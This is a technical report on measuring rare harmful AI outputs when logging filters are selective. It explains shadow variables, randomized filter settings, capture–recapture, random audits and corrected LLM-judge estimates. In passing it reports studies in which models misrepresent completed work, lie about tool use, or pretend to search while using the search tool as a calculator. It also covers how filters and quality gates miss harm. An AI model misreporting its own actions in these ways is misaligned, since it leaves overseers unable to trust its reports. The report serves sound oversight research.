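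On 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, making them unsearchable, and that the replacements "further skewed" the sample. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose and to formally find that the full logs contain, or would have shown, substantial reproduction of their articles. A court can fill gaps in the evidence by ruling against the party that lost the records, but the ruling would not reveal the true rate. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and said that the publishers were trying to invade users' privacy, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

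The request for sanctions still appears to be undecided. On 2 November 2026, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the judge had not yet ruled on the motions for summary judgment, which could settle the wider case without a trial.

### Comparing a public log with a private one

Analysts can also check how much selection matters by comparing two logs collected in different ways. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, OpenAI, 2026) compares ChatGPT's production traffic with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats.

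Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations, removed the last answer from each, and had five newer OpenAI models write a replacement. An automated grader checked the new answers for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. The researchers compared the resulting rates with those in roughly 200,000 or more production conversations for each model.

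In 95% of cases, the WildChat rate was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. This is impressive for data two to three years out of date, given that the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, but it is too imprecise for many decisions. If the WildChat rate were 0.1%, the production rate could be anywhere from 0.009% to 1.1%, so a regulator with a 1% limit could not be sure that the model complied.

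For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with AI agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. A few very large misses probably account for much of that figure, since few predictions overall were off by more than a factor of 11. WildChat contains little agent-like work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

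Because the models wrote new answers, the comparison tests how people's prompts came to be in the log, not whether harmful outputs are more or less likely to stay there. Nobody could have deleted or reported an answer that did not yet exist, so the experiment's design removed the arrow from harm to recording. Good agreement between WildChat and production is therefore no evidence that users rarely delete harmful answers.

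The predictions were still wrong when the prompts were much closer to those in production. Williams and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation on OpenAI's own recent traffic, and their predictions for three models were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for WildChat. Some of their largest errors arose because the test system did not behave like the real one. For example, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its search tool as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the true figure was 35.2.

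The production benchmark was itself a filtered log. Williams and colleagues left out chats by OpenAI employees and traffic from the coding agent Codex, as well as the temporary chats, attachments, business and API traffic and non-consenting users mentioned earlier.

The exclusions of attachments and whole products are rules that an engineer could read in the code, and OpenAI could measure that traffic separately. Excluding Codex matters especially for the agent-related categories, because even the "true" rates for these came from ChatGPT, where agents do much less of the work. The exclusions of temporary chats and of users who withheld consent depend on people's choices, and WildChat also contains only conversations that people agreed to share. A sensitive conversation that someone avoids sharing is likely to be missing from both logs, so the two could agree closely even if such conversations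 produced far more harm.

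## Can another signal about the unrecorded outputs fill the gap?

When harm itself affects whether an output is recorded, stored scores alone are not enough to tell World A from World B. The analyst also needs other evidence, such as a signal that responds to harm but not to recording, a random change to the filter, or a second list of harmful outputs. Each requires its own assumption, and when harm is rare, a small error in that assumption can change the estimate greatly.

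### A signal that responds only to harm

A *shadow variable*, Z, is a signal that the operator has for every output. It is related to whether the output is harmful (Y), but once Y is known, it has no link to whether the output was recorded (R). The graph is R ← Y → Z, with no arrow between Z and R and no hidden feature that influences both. *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (2024) gives a medical example in which some people's drinking habits are missing from the data. Alcoholic hepatitis serves as the shadow variable because long-term drinking is one of its main causes.

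This method assumes that the signal fires on the same share of harmful outputs whether or not they were recorded, and that the same is true of harmless outputs. The analyst can then measure the rates for harmful and harmless outputs in the log and apply them to the unrecorded outputs. The method based on stored scores instead assumes that recorded and unrecorded outputs with the same score are harmful equally often.

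Let q be the harmful share of the unrecorded outputs. The signal fires on some of the harmful ones and some of the harmless ones, so

P(Z=1 | R=0) = q × P(Z=1 | Y=1, R=0) + (1−q) × P(Z=1 | Y=0, R=0)

The log can't supply the two rates on the right, because they concern outputs without verdicts. But Z is independent of R once Y is fixed, so we can replace R=0 with R=1 in both. Solving for q gives

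q = [P(Z=1 | R=0) − P(Z=1 | Y=0, R=1)] / [P(Z=1 | Y=1, R=1) − P(Z=1 | Y=0, R=1)]

Suppose the signal behaves like this in the running example:

| Outputs | Number | Signal fires on | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, harmful | 1,500 | 600 | 40% |
| Recorded, harmless | 8,500 | 85 | 1.0% |
| Unrecorded | 990,000 | 10,890 | 1.1% |

If every unrecorded output were harmless, the signal would fire on 9,900 of them. It actually fires on 10,890, which is 990 more. Replacing a harmless output with a harmful one adds 0.39 firings on average, so there are 990/0.39, or about 2,540, unrecorded harmful outputs. Adding the 1,500 recorded harmful outputs gives a harm rate of 0.40%.

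Mohan derived an equivalent formula for a medical trial in which a patient's outcome affects whether anyone records it, with the treatment as the signal. The formula fails if the signal is unrelated to the outcome, because its denominator is then zero. The signal must also have at least as many values as the missing variable, so a yes-or-no signal is enough for a yes-or-no verdict but not for three grades of harm.

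An analyst who treated Z as a stored score would get a very different answer. In the log, 87.6% of the outputs on which the signal fires are harmful, as are 9.7% of the others. Applying those shares to the unrecorded outputs would give a harm rate of 10.6%. The shares are much too high for the unrecorded outputs because the filter is more likely to record harmful outputs than harmless ones, whether or not the signal fires on them.

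A shadow variable can also show that harm affects recording, which the log alone cannot. If harm had no effect on recording in the example, 15% of the unrecorded outputs would be harmful, and the signal would fire on 6.85% of all unrecorded outputs rather than the actual 1.1%. *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) measures this dependence with an odds ratio. In the example, the odds of being recorded are about 69 times as high for a harmful output as for a harmless one.

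### A difference of a tenth of a percentage point

The estimate of 2,540 depends on the difference between 1.1% and 1.0%. The table shows what happens if the signal behaves differently on unrecorded outputs.

| False-alarm rate among unrecorded outputs | Detection rate among unrecorded outputs | Unrecorded harmful outputs | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 40% | 2,540 | 0.40% |
| 0.9% | 40% | 5,060 | 0.66% |
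| 1.1% | 40% | 0 | 0.15% |
| 1.0% | 20% | 5,210 | 0.67% |
| 0.9% | 20% | 10,370 | 1.19% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 0.9% doubles the estimated number of unrecorded harmful outputs. The detection rate would have to fall by half to have a similar effect.

Chance alone can produce errors of this size. The 1.0% rate comes from 85 false alarms among 8,500 harmless outputs, so its standard error is about 0.11 percentage points, slightly more than the difference the estimate depends on. The estimate of 2,540 therefore has a standard error of about 2,700, and a 95% interval runs from zero to nearly 8,000. If the filter and the traffic stayed the same for a year, the standard error for an average month would fall to about 790.

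The signal still greatly lowers the upper bound on the harm rate. The harm rate would be highest if the signal never gave a false alarm on an unrecorded output. In that case, 10,890 firings at a detection rate of 40% would mean 27,225 harmful unrecorded outputs. The harm rate is therefore at most about 2.9%, compared with a worst-case upper bound of 99.15% without the signal. This limit holds whatever the false-alarm rate is, but it would rise to 5.6% if the detection rate among unrecorded outputs were only 20%.

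*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) shows how little an analyst can learn from a poor signal even when the assumptions hold. A German bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. In 2013, Bücker and two colleagues estimated how strongly acceptance depended on whether an applicant would repay, using the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable. They chose it because it was the least significant predictor of acceptance.

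The new analysis found that it barely predicted repayment either. Its test statistic was 0.33, where a common rule of thumb asks for at least 10. The 2013 estimate implies that the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for good risks than for bad ones, but the nominal 95% range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000. (Bücker warns that even this range may not have the stated coverage.)

### Why a second classifier may not qualify

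Running a second classifier over all the outputs would give a signal Z for each one. But if the filter also reads the text, the two classifiers are likely to respond to the same features. The graph then contains the path Z ← text → filter's score → R, which stays open even when the harm verdict is held fixed.

A harmless passage from a crime novel may sound alarming enough for the filter to store it, and it may fool the second classifier for the same reason. The harmless outputs in the log would then be unusually alarming, and the 1.0% false-alarm rate would be too high for the unrecorded outputs. The harmful outputs in the log may also be unusually blatant, in which case the 40% detection rate is too high as well. Both errors make the estimated harm rate too low. If the correct rates were 0.9% and 20%, the harm rate would be 1.19%, and a model that seemed to be well below a 1% limit would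 exceed it.

The problem is easy to spot when the formula gives a negative number of harmful outputs, as it would if the second classifier fired on 5% of the recorded harmless outputs and only 1.1% of the unrecorded outputs. It can go unnoticed when the estimate looks reasonable.

Bücker proves a related result for a lender that accepts applicants using the score that best predicts default within some class of formulas. If a characteristic improves the prediction within that class, the score includes it, so it affects acceptance and can't be a valid shadow variable. Characteristics that don't improve the prediction play no part in the decision, but the analyst can learn little about default from them.

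The data fit this pattern. The German bank had recorded 13 characteristics. Only the credit bureau score predicted repayment well enough to be useful, and it was also one of the three that most affected acceptance. In 1.8 million applications to the online lender Lending Club in 2014, all six characteristics affected the decision. The credit score explained about five times as much of the lending decision as of repayment. A test that assumed the score's effect was linear made it look much less influential, because Lending Club had a minimum score and a straight line can't represent a cut-off. Analysts could make the same mistake if they assume linear effects when a filter uses a threshold.

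The theorem concerns the characteristics that go into a score, but the same reasoning applies to a second classifier. A well-trained filter uses whatever it can find in the text that predicts harm, so a different model reading the same text will have difficulty finding evidence of harm that is unrelated to the filter's decision.

A characteristic is not much help as a shadow variable if the score already uses part of its information. In Bücker's simulations, the characteristic became a good shadow variable only when it mattered in a form that the score could not use at all, such as a squared term when the score was linear. Bücker also suggests looking for cases where the score was built to predict a different outcome or came from a different population.

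For an AI model, this favours evidence that the filter does not use. If the model writes code, for example, the signal might be whether an automatic backup had to restore files within the next hour. The operator would need to log this for every output, including those whose text it did not keep, and would have to avoid using the signal to choose outputs for review. If engineers investigated every restored backup and judged the output responsible, that would add the arrow Z → R.

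### Bounds from an imperfect signal

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong propose a method that finds every rate compatible with a signal too crude to give a single answer. Such a signal, called a *weak shadow variable*, does not have to be accurate or take many values. But once an output's true value is known, the signal must still be unrelated to whether the output was recorded.

For each true value y, let w(y) be the number of unrecorded cases for every recorded one. For each value f of the signal, the numbers must satisfy

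Σ_y (recorded cases with signal f and value y) × w(y) = unrecorded cases with signal f

The w(y) can't be negative, but are otherwise unknown. The analyst finds the values that give the lowest possible average outcome, and then those that give the highest. Both searches are *linear programs*, meaning the quantity to minimise or maximise and all the constraints are linear. Standard software solves them quickly.

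When reviewers give only a yes-or-no verdict, the running example has two equations and two unknowns, so the lowest and highest possible harm rates are both 0.40%. Suppose reviewers also grade the harm, and that 1,000 of the 1,500 harmful outputs in the log are minor and 500 are severe. The signal fires on 30% of the minor outputs and 60% of the severe ones, which gives the same total of 600 firings as before.

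Let m and s be the numbers of minor and severe harmful outputs that went unrecorded. The signal fired 990 times more often than it would have if all the unrecorded outputs were harmless, so

0.29m + 0.59s = 990

There are about 3,410 unrecorded harmful outputs if all of them are minor and about 1,680 if all are severe, so the harm rate is between 0.32% and 0.49%. The yes-or-no formula gave 0.40% because it relies on an unstated assumption that the filter keeps minor and severe harm at the same rate.

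Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Human annotators had rated all of them from 1 to 5, so the true average was known. A language model then simulated a randomly chosen customer and estimated how likely that customer was to leave a rating. The researchers hid ratings according to those probabilities. Language models also supplied the signals by answering questions about each conversation, such as whether the customer's problem was solved.

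In the current version of the paper, the signal narrows the average interval by about 89%, from 2.05 points to 0.23. The midpoints of the intervals also have about 41% lower error than estimates from classical methods for data missing not at random.

Impersonal, factual questions, such as whether an auditor would consider the issue resolved, gave narrower intervals on average than questions the language model answered as a particular customer, using a description of that customer's personality. Answers given as the customer could predict the rating better, but they were also more likely to reflect traits that affect whether the customer leaves a rating. For a filtered log, this suggests asking, for instance, whether an output contains working instructions for a weapon rather than whether a user would find it upsetting enough to report.

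The experiment does not show that the assumption holds for real customers, because a language model simulated the decisions to leave ratings. The results may also be worse for rare harm. An interval 0.23 wide on a scale from 1 to 5 covers about 6% of the range, but an interval six percentage points wide would be little use for estimating a harm rate near 0.4%.

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong also show how to widen the interval if the signal may still be linked to recording. The analyst chooses by what factor the odds of being unrecorded can vary with the signal among outputs with the same verdict. In the running example, allowing those odds to be up to 10% higher or lower than the overall odds for that verdict gives a harm rate between 0.15% and 0.68%. Even this small allowance makes it possible that the filter missed nothing.

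### Varying the filter at random

An *instrument* for recording affects whether an output is recorded but is unrelated to harm, which is the opposite of a shadow variable. Some papers call a shadow variable a "nonresponse instrument", so the terms are easy to confuse.

*A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses an HIV survey in Mochudi, Botswana, as an example. Some people declined a test, perhaps for reasons related to their risk of infection. The survey assigned interviewers at random, and an interviewer's experience affected how well they persuaded people to take the test. Experience therefore affected whether the survey had a person's result, but not whether that person had HIV.

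An operator can create an instrument by randomly assigning each output to one of two filter settings. Since the assignment is random, the harm rate is the same in both groups, apart from chance. It must therefore lie within the worst-case bounds for each group:

| Setting | Recorded as harmful | Recorded as harmless | No verdict | Bounds on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, keeps 1% | 0.15% | 0.85% | 99% | 0.15% to 99.15% |
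| Loose, keeps 20% | 0.35% | 19.65% | 80% | 0.35% to 80.35% |

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove that an analyst should take the highest of the lower bounds and the lowest of the upper bounds, and that without further assumptions no narrower range is guaranteed to contain the true rate. Their main example is a court that assigns defendants at random to judges. If a judge refuses bail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed a crime while released, but a more lenient judge might have granted bail.

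Both of the best bounds in the table come from the loose setting. This always happens if the loose setting keeps everything the strict one would have kept, because it then records at least as many harmful outputs and at least as many harmless ones. The operator could therefore have obtained the same bounds by using the loose setting throughout.

Variation in logging settings helps more when the settings favour different outputs. Suppose one setting keeps suspicious outputs and records 0.35% of all outputs as harmful and 0.65% as harmless. The other keeps mostly innocent-looking outputs and records 0.05% of all outputs as harmful and 19.95% as harmless. The share of outputs that are harmful is then at least 0.35%, from the first setting, and at most 80.05%, from the second.

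The upper bound stays high because it can't fall below the share of outputs without a verdict. To bring it down to 1%, reviewers would have to judge at least 99% of the outputs under one of the settings. They could do this with little work if that setting applied to only a small random group of outputs, but this would amount to a random audit.

*Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes* (2023) also uses an instrument to narrow the bounds on an outcome, and covers imperfect instruments that are still related to the outcome. For example, users might notice that the loose setting stores more of their chats and stop asking for harmful things. The harm rates in the two groups would then differ, and the analyst could no longer combine the bounds without allowing for that difference.

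An analyst who wants a single number can divide the change in recorded harm by the change in recording. In the first table, this is (0.35 − 0.15)/(20 − 1), or 1.05%. But what this number means depends on a further assumption:

- Chen, Li and Mao show that it equals the overall harm rate if hidden features that make outputs harmful are unrelated to how much the setting affects recording. They consider this assumption very strong and often implausible.
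- Zhang and colleagues assume that the chance of *not* recording an output is one factor for the setting multiplied by another for the output's hidden features. The 1.05% is then the harmful share of the unrecorded outputs, which makes the overall harm rate 1.19%.

Both assumptions fail if the two settings are different cut-offs on the same classifier's score. The 1.05% is then the harmful share of outputs that score between the cut-offs. Outputs that score below both cut-offs are probably harmful less often. If 0.1% of them are harmful, the overall harm rate is 0.35% + 0.08% = 0.43%, less than half of either estimate.

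The operator can make the multiplicative assumption true by design, using another form of random audit. The system could store a random sample of the outputs that the filter drops, at a rate that varies randomly between groups. An output would then go unrecorded only if the filter dropped it and the sample left it out, and the chance of the sample leaving it out would not depend on its content.

An instrument must also substantially affect recording. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) describes an election survey that randomly varied whether people got a postcard in advance, which version of the questionnaire and title they saw, and whether a prepaid reward was visible. Together, these features had no clear effect on whether people responded (p = 0.418), so the researchers did not use them as instruments and relied instead on records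 of repeated contact attempts.

Even a strong instrument may work better for bounds than for a single answer. Chen, Li and Mao simulated ten loan officers who differed in how readily they approved applications, and trained models to predict repayment. Models trained using bounds were more accurate than those trained using the single-answer formula, even when the formula's assumption was true. The researchers suggest this is because the ratio in the formula is hard to estimate.

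### Counting the overlap between two lists

A second list of harmful outputs can show how many the filter misses. Ecologists use the same idea, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many of a second catch have marks.

Suppose the filter catches 1,500 harmful outputs in a month. Users report 200 outputs that reviewers confirm as harmful, and the filter caught 75 of these, or 37.5%. If it catches the same share of all harmful outputs, there were 1,500/0.375 = 4,000, and the harm rate is 0.40%.

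| | Users reported it | Users did not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter caught it | 75 | 1,425 | 1,500 |
| Filter missed it | 125 | 2,375 | 2,500 |
| **Total** | **200** | **3,800** | **4,000** |

The lists supply every number in the table except the 2,375 cases on neither list and the totals that include them. The method needs no verdicts on a random sample, and it works even if users report only 5% of the harm, as long as the filter catches reported and unreported cases at the same rate. Reviewers also have to match the lists correctly, because failing to link a report to its record in the log would make the filter's catch rate look lower than it is.

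The estimate of 4,000 has a standard error of about 350, but a violation of the main assumption can cause a much larger error. The filter catches 37.5% of reported cases. If it is only half as likely to catch unreported ones, it catches 18.75% of them, and the 1,425 it caught represent 7,600. Adding the 200 reported cases gives a total of 7,800, or 0.78% of all outputs. If the filter is instead twice as likely to catch unreported cases as reported ones, the total is only 2,100.

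Both kinds of dependence are plausible. Classifiers and users both recognise blatant harm more easily, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A user's report might also prompt the system to store the chat, and the estimate would again be too low if an analyst counted that chat as caught by the filter. But if the system hides flagged outputs from users, they can report only what the filter missed, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

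The two lists can't show which of these is happening. They supply three counts, and the calculation uses all three to estimate the total and the chance of appearing on each list, so no data is left to test whether the lists are independent.

Sorting the cases by type can reduce the problem. Suppose reviewers label each harmful output as blatant or subtle, and the counts are as follows:

| Type of harm | Caught by filter | Reported by users | On both lists | Estimated total |
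|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 600 | 100 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Subtle | 900 | 100 | 15 | 6,000 |
| **Sum of the two** | **1,500** | **200** | **75** | **7,000** |

The lists have the same totals as before, but the estimate rises from 4,000 to 7,000. The filter catches 60% of blatant harm and 15% of subtle harm, and users are also much more likely to report blatant harm. The earlier estimate didn't account for this because it combined the two types. The estimate for subtle harm depends on only 15 matches, so its standard error is about 1,400. The labels may also miss further differences within each type.

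The shadow variable and the two lists both gave a harm rate of about 0.40%. Their agreement doesn't confirm that figure, because both estimates are too low if blatant harm is easier to detect by every available means. Agreement would be more convincing if the methods were likely to err in opposite directions.

With a third list, the analyst could test whether pairs of lists are related, but would have to assume something about how all three combine. Theodoro's simulations of three incomplete logs showed that such estimates can fail badly when one of the logs cannot record some actions. Harmful outputs raise the same problem. If someone asks for instructions to commit a crime and gets them in innocent-looking language, the filter may never flag the answer and the user has no reason to report it. Such outputs would be missing from both lists however long the operator kept the lists, and the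 overlap would not reveal them.

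## How much does a random audit of unrecorded outputs settle?

In a *random audit*, the operator samples the unrecorded outputs with known probabilities, and reviewers judge each sampled output for harm. This makes the harm rate recoverable whatever the filter did, because the operator set the sampling probabilities and doesn't have to infer them from an assumed graph.

### Thirty harmful outputs in ten thousand

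In the running example, the filter dropped 990,000 outputs. Suppose the operator can still retrieve them, and reviewers find 30 harmful outputs in a random sample of 10,000. Each dropped output had a 1 in 99 chance of selection, so each harmful one in the sample represents 99, which gives an estimate of 2,970 harmful outputs among those dropped. Adding the 1,500 in the log brings the estimated total to 4,470, or 0.45% of all outputs.

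The general formula covers any set of known probabilities. For output i, let yᵢ be its harm verdict, let Vᵢ be 1 if reviewers judged it and 0 if they did not, and let πᵢ be the chance that they would judge it, given what the filter had already done with it. For N outputs, the estimate is

harm rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ Vᵢyᵢ/πᵢ

The probability πᵢ is 1 for logged outputs and 1/99 for the rest. Each term equals yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and zero otherwise, so on average it equals yᵢ, and the sum equals the true number of harmful outputs on average. This sum is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, introduced in a 1952 paper.

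The argument doesn't depend on why the filter dropped an output. Harm may have influenced the filter directly, or through some feature of the text that nobody stored. The argument requires only that harm not influence which outputs the audit selects, and selecting them with a random number generator guarantees this.

A count of 30 has an exact 95% Poisson interval of about 20.2 to 42.8. Multiplying both ends by 99 and adding the 1,500 logged cases puts the harm rate between 0.35% and 0.57%, so a regulator with a limit of 1% can now tell that the model complies. The audit also rules out both World A, where it would have found about five harmful outputs, and World B, where it would have found about 136. These two worlds could not be distinguished from the log alone. The filter caught an estimated 34% of harmful outputs (1,500 of roughly 4,470).

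Precision depends mostly on the number of outputs audited and hardly at all on their share of the traffic. An audit of 10,000 outputs would estimate the harm rate of 99 million dropped outputs almost as precisely as that of a smaller set. But a much smaller audit would not have been enough. If reviewers had judged 1,000 outputs and found three harmful, the interval would have run from 0.21% to 1.02%.

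### Discard piles and prevalence figures

Lawyers face the same problem when a company has to hand over the relevant documents among millions. Search terms or a classifier select the documents, and the rest are called the *null set*. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a random sample of the null set, large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, which takes about 2,400 documents. The drug maker Mallinckrodt had objected to the expense but gave the court no evidence of it.

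*Elusion* is the share of the discard pile that is relevant, and a low figure can be misleading. In the running example it is only 0.3%, but the pile is so large that it holds twice as many harmful outputs as the log. *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an order from the same court, therefore calls for an estimate of *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. It describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, though not proof of one, and the filter's recall is only 34%.

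The order also requires a check on the human reviewers. When software has excluded some documents, an expert judges 500 that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody read, without knowing which group each document came from. An equivalent audit of an AI model would mix in some of the 8,500 outputs logged as harmless. Hiding the source matters because reviewers can become biased when they know that every document they see was originally judged irrelevant, according to ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence.

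Online platforms use random samples to estimate *prevalence*, the share of views that go to content breaking their rules. Facebook (2019) counts views because content does harm when people see it, and a few items get most of the views. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues describe typical daily samples of 10,000 to 100,000 items for each policy area, enough to detect a change of about 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next. They also found that prevalence correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports, so a company that watched only reports could easily miss a rise in harm.

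### Harms too rare to find

If the audit had found no harmful outputs, some of the dropped outputs could still be harmful. When a share p of outputs is harmful, n random draws all miss the harm with probability (1−p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. After n draws with no harmful outputs, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 10,000 draws the bound is 0.03%, or about 300 of the 990,000 dropped outputs.

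The same calculation gives the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At a rate of 0.003%, it is about 100,000. Sheahan and Carroll give this rate for their samples of 100,000 conversations, and Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT's traffic at that rate or above.

If 0.003% of a model's outputs were harmful, a model that gives a billion outputs a month would still produce 30,000 harmful ones each month. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour developers never saw in testing is likely to become prominent after release because people use these models at such a large scale.

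Seeing one case is also a long way from measuring the rate. One case in 100,000 draws is compatible with anything from about 0.00003% to 0.006%. To know a rate to within about a fifth of its value, an analyst needs roughly 100 cases:

| True harm rate | Draws for a 95% chance of one case | Draws to know the rate to within about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.03% | 10,000 | 320,000 |
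| 0.003% | 100,000 | 3.2 million |

The last figure is more than three months of traffic in the running example. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a 2023 set of guidelines for lawyers, recommends a default sample of 6,000 documents from those that search terms have excluded. It adds that if relevant documents are extremely rare, even the largest manageable sample may not give a useful margin of error, and lawyers then need other kinds of evidence.

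### Sampling more where the score is high

If the operator kept a classifier's score for each unrecorded output, an audit can sample high-scoring outputs at a higher rate and correct for this by weighting each sampled output by the inverse of its probability of selection. Whether this helps depends on how well the score predicts the harm that the filter missed.

Suppose that 90,000 of the dropped outputs have fairly high scores and 900,000 have low ones. The operator randomly samples 5,000 from each group, so each harmful output found adds 18 to the estimated total if it is from the first group and 180 if it is from the second. The table compares this with a simple random audit of 10,000 dropped outputs, assuming in both cases that 2,970 of the dropped outputs are harmful.

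| | Score finds most of the harm | Score misses most of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs with higher scores | 2,700 | 900 |
| Harmful outputs with low scores | 270 | 2,070 |
| Cases found, simple audit | About 30 | About 30 |
| Cases found, half from each group | About 150 | About 60 |
| Standard error, simple audit | 540 outputs | 540 outputs |
| Standard error, half from each group | 305 outputs | 620 outputs |

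The weighted audit is as precise as a simple one three times its size if the score is good. With a poor score, it finds twice as many harmful outputs as the simple audit but gives a worse estimate, because it takes few samples from the group that contains most of the harm. An operator who chose the audit that found more harmful outputs would then choose the wrong design. If the classifier can't detect some kind of harm, the score doesn't help find it, and only the number of low-scoring outputs sampled matters.

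Dobi and colleagues found that, in production, weighting by risk score raised the share of sampled items that broke the rules by a factor of 6 to 11. In their simulations, moderate weighting narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but very aggressive weighting produced one 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did. When they made the simulated score less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased, but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

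A weighted sample can also give accurate estimates with confidence intervals too wide to confirm their accuracy. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) cut a test set of about a million simulated bank transactions to 3,753. They kept every transaction labelled as money laundering and sampled the rest with known probabilities. For two detection programs, the weighted sample usually gave a standard accuracy score within about three percentage points of the score on the full set. But the 95% intervals were 27 to 55 points wide, because each thinly sampled transaction stood for hundreds of others.

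### When the judge makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the reviewers make no errors. Careful human review of 10,000 outputs a month is expensive, and many companies now use a language model as the judge. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. The false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity.

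Even a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% can flag more than twice as many outputs as are harmful. If 4,000 of a million outputs are harmful (0.4%), it flags 3,600 of them along with 4,980 harmless ones. The flagged share is then 0.858%, and most of the flags are false.

If we know both error rates, we can undo this with the same formula as for the shadow variable, treating the judge's flag as the signal:

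harm rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.858% − 0.5%)/(90% − 0.5%), or 0.4%. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model judges and shows that the raw flagged share is too high whenever the true rate is low enough. For this judge, it is too high at any harm rate below about 4.8%.

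A small error in the false-alarm rate again affects the estimate most. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.6% and the analyst used 0.5%, the estimate would be 0.51% instead of 0.4%, whereas a true sensitivity of 80% would change it only to 0.36%. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, humans would have to check about 19,000 harmless outputs, which is almost twice the work of the human audit that the judge was supposed to replace.

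*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, sets its estimate of the harm rate to zero when the formula gives a negative number. This is sensible, but a zero obtained this way is weak evidence that there is no harm.

The correction fails if the judge never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one test batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, the gate catches at most 13% of such defects. The true defect rate can't be estimated from the share of conversations the gate flags, because that share would be zero whether defects were common or rare. However, in a set of 220 conversations, the model behind the gate wrote notes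 about suspected bugs in 125, but nobody had connected the notes to the gate.

The judge's error rates must also hold for the outputs being estimated. As with the shadow variable, rates measured on a filtered log may be wrong for the outputs that the filter dropped. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of outputs changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on the true verdict. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this condition can fail badly between models. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect judgment, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.38 on another's. Applying the judge's error rates from one model to both sets of biology answers led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. Dobi and colleagues avoid the problem by sending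 part of each random sample to human reviewers, so that the error rates come from the same population as the estimate.

### Many machine verdicts and a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference*, which researchers introduced in 2023, uses such a random subsample more directly. The machine judges everything, humans judge a random part of it, and the analyst subtracts the machine's average error on that part:

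harm rate = machine's flagged share overall − (machine's flagged share − human harmful share) in the human sample

Suppose the same judge grades all 990,000 dropped outputs and flags 7,608 of them. In the audit sample of 10,000, it flags 77 outputs, while humans find 30 harmful, an excess of 47. Multiplying that excess by 99 to scale it to all the dropped outputs gives 4,653. Subtracting this from 7,608 leaves an estimate of 2,955 harmful outputs among those dropped, close to the 2,970 estimated from the human verdicts alone. The analyst doesn't need to estimate the judge's sensitivity or false-alarm rate for this calculation.

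This is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge adds noise. A refinement called PPI++ lets the analyst decide how much to rely on the machine:

harm rate = human harmful share + λ × (machine's flagged share overall − machine's flagged share in the human sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the machine. The best value depends on how closely the machine's verdicts follow the human ones, and here it is about 0.35. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Applied to this audit, their formulas give the following standard errors for the number of harmful outputs among those dropped:

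| Method, with 10,000 human verdicts | Judge with 0.5% false alarms | Judge with 0.05% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | About 800 | About 310 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | About 720 | About 280 |
| Human verdicts only | About 540 | About 540 |
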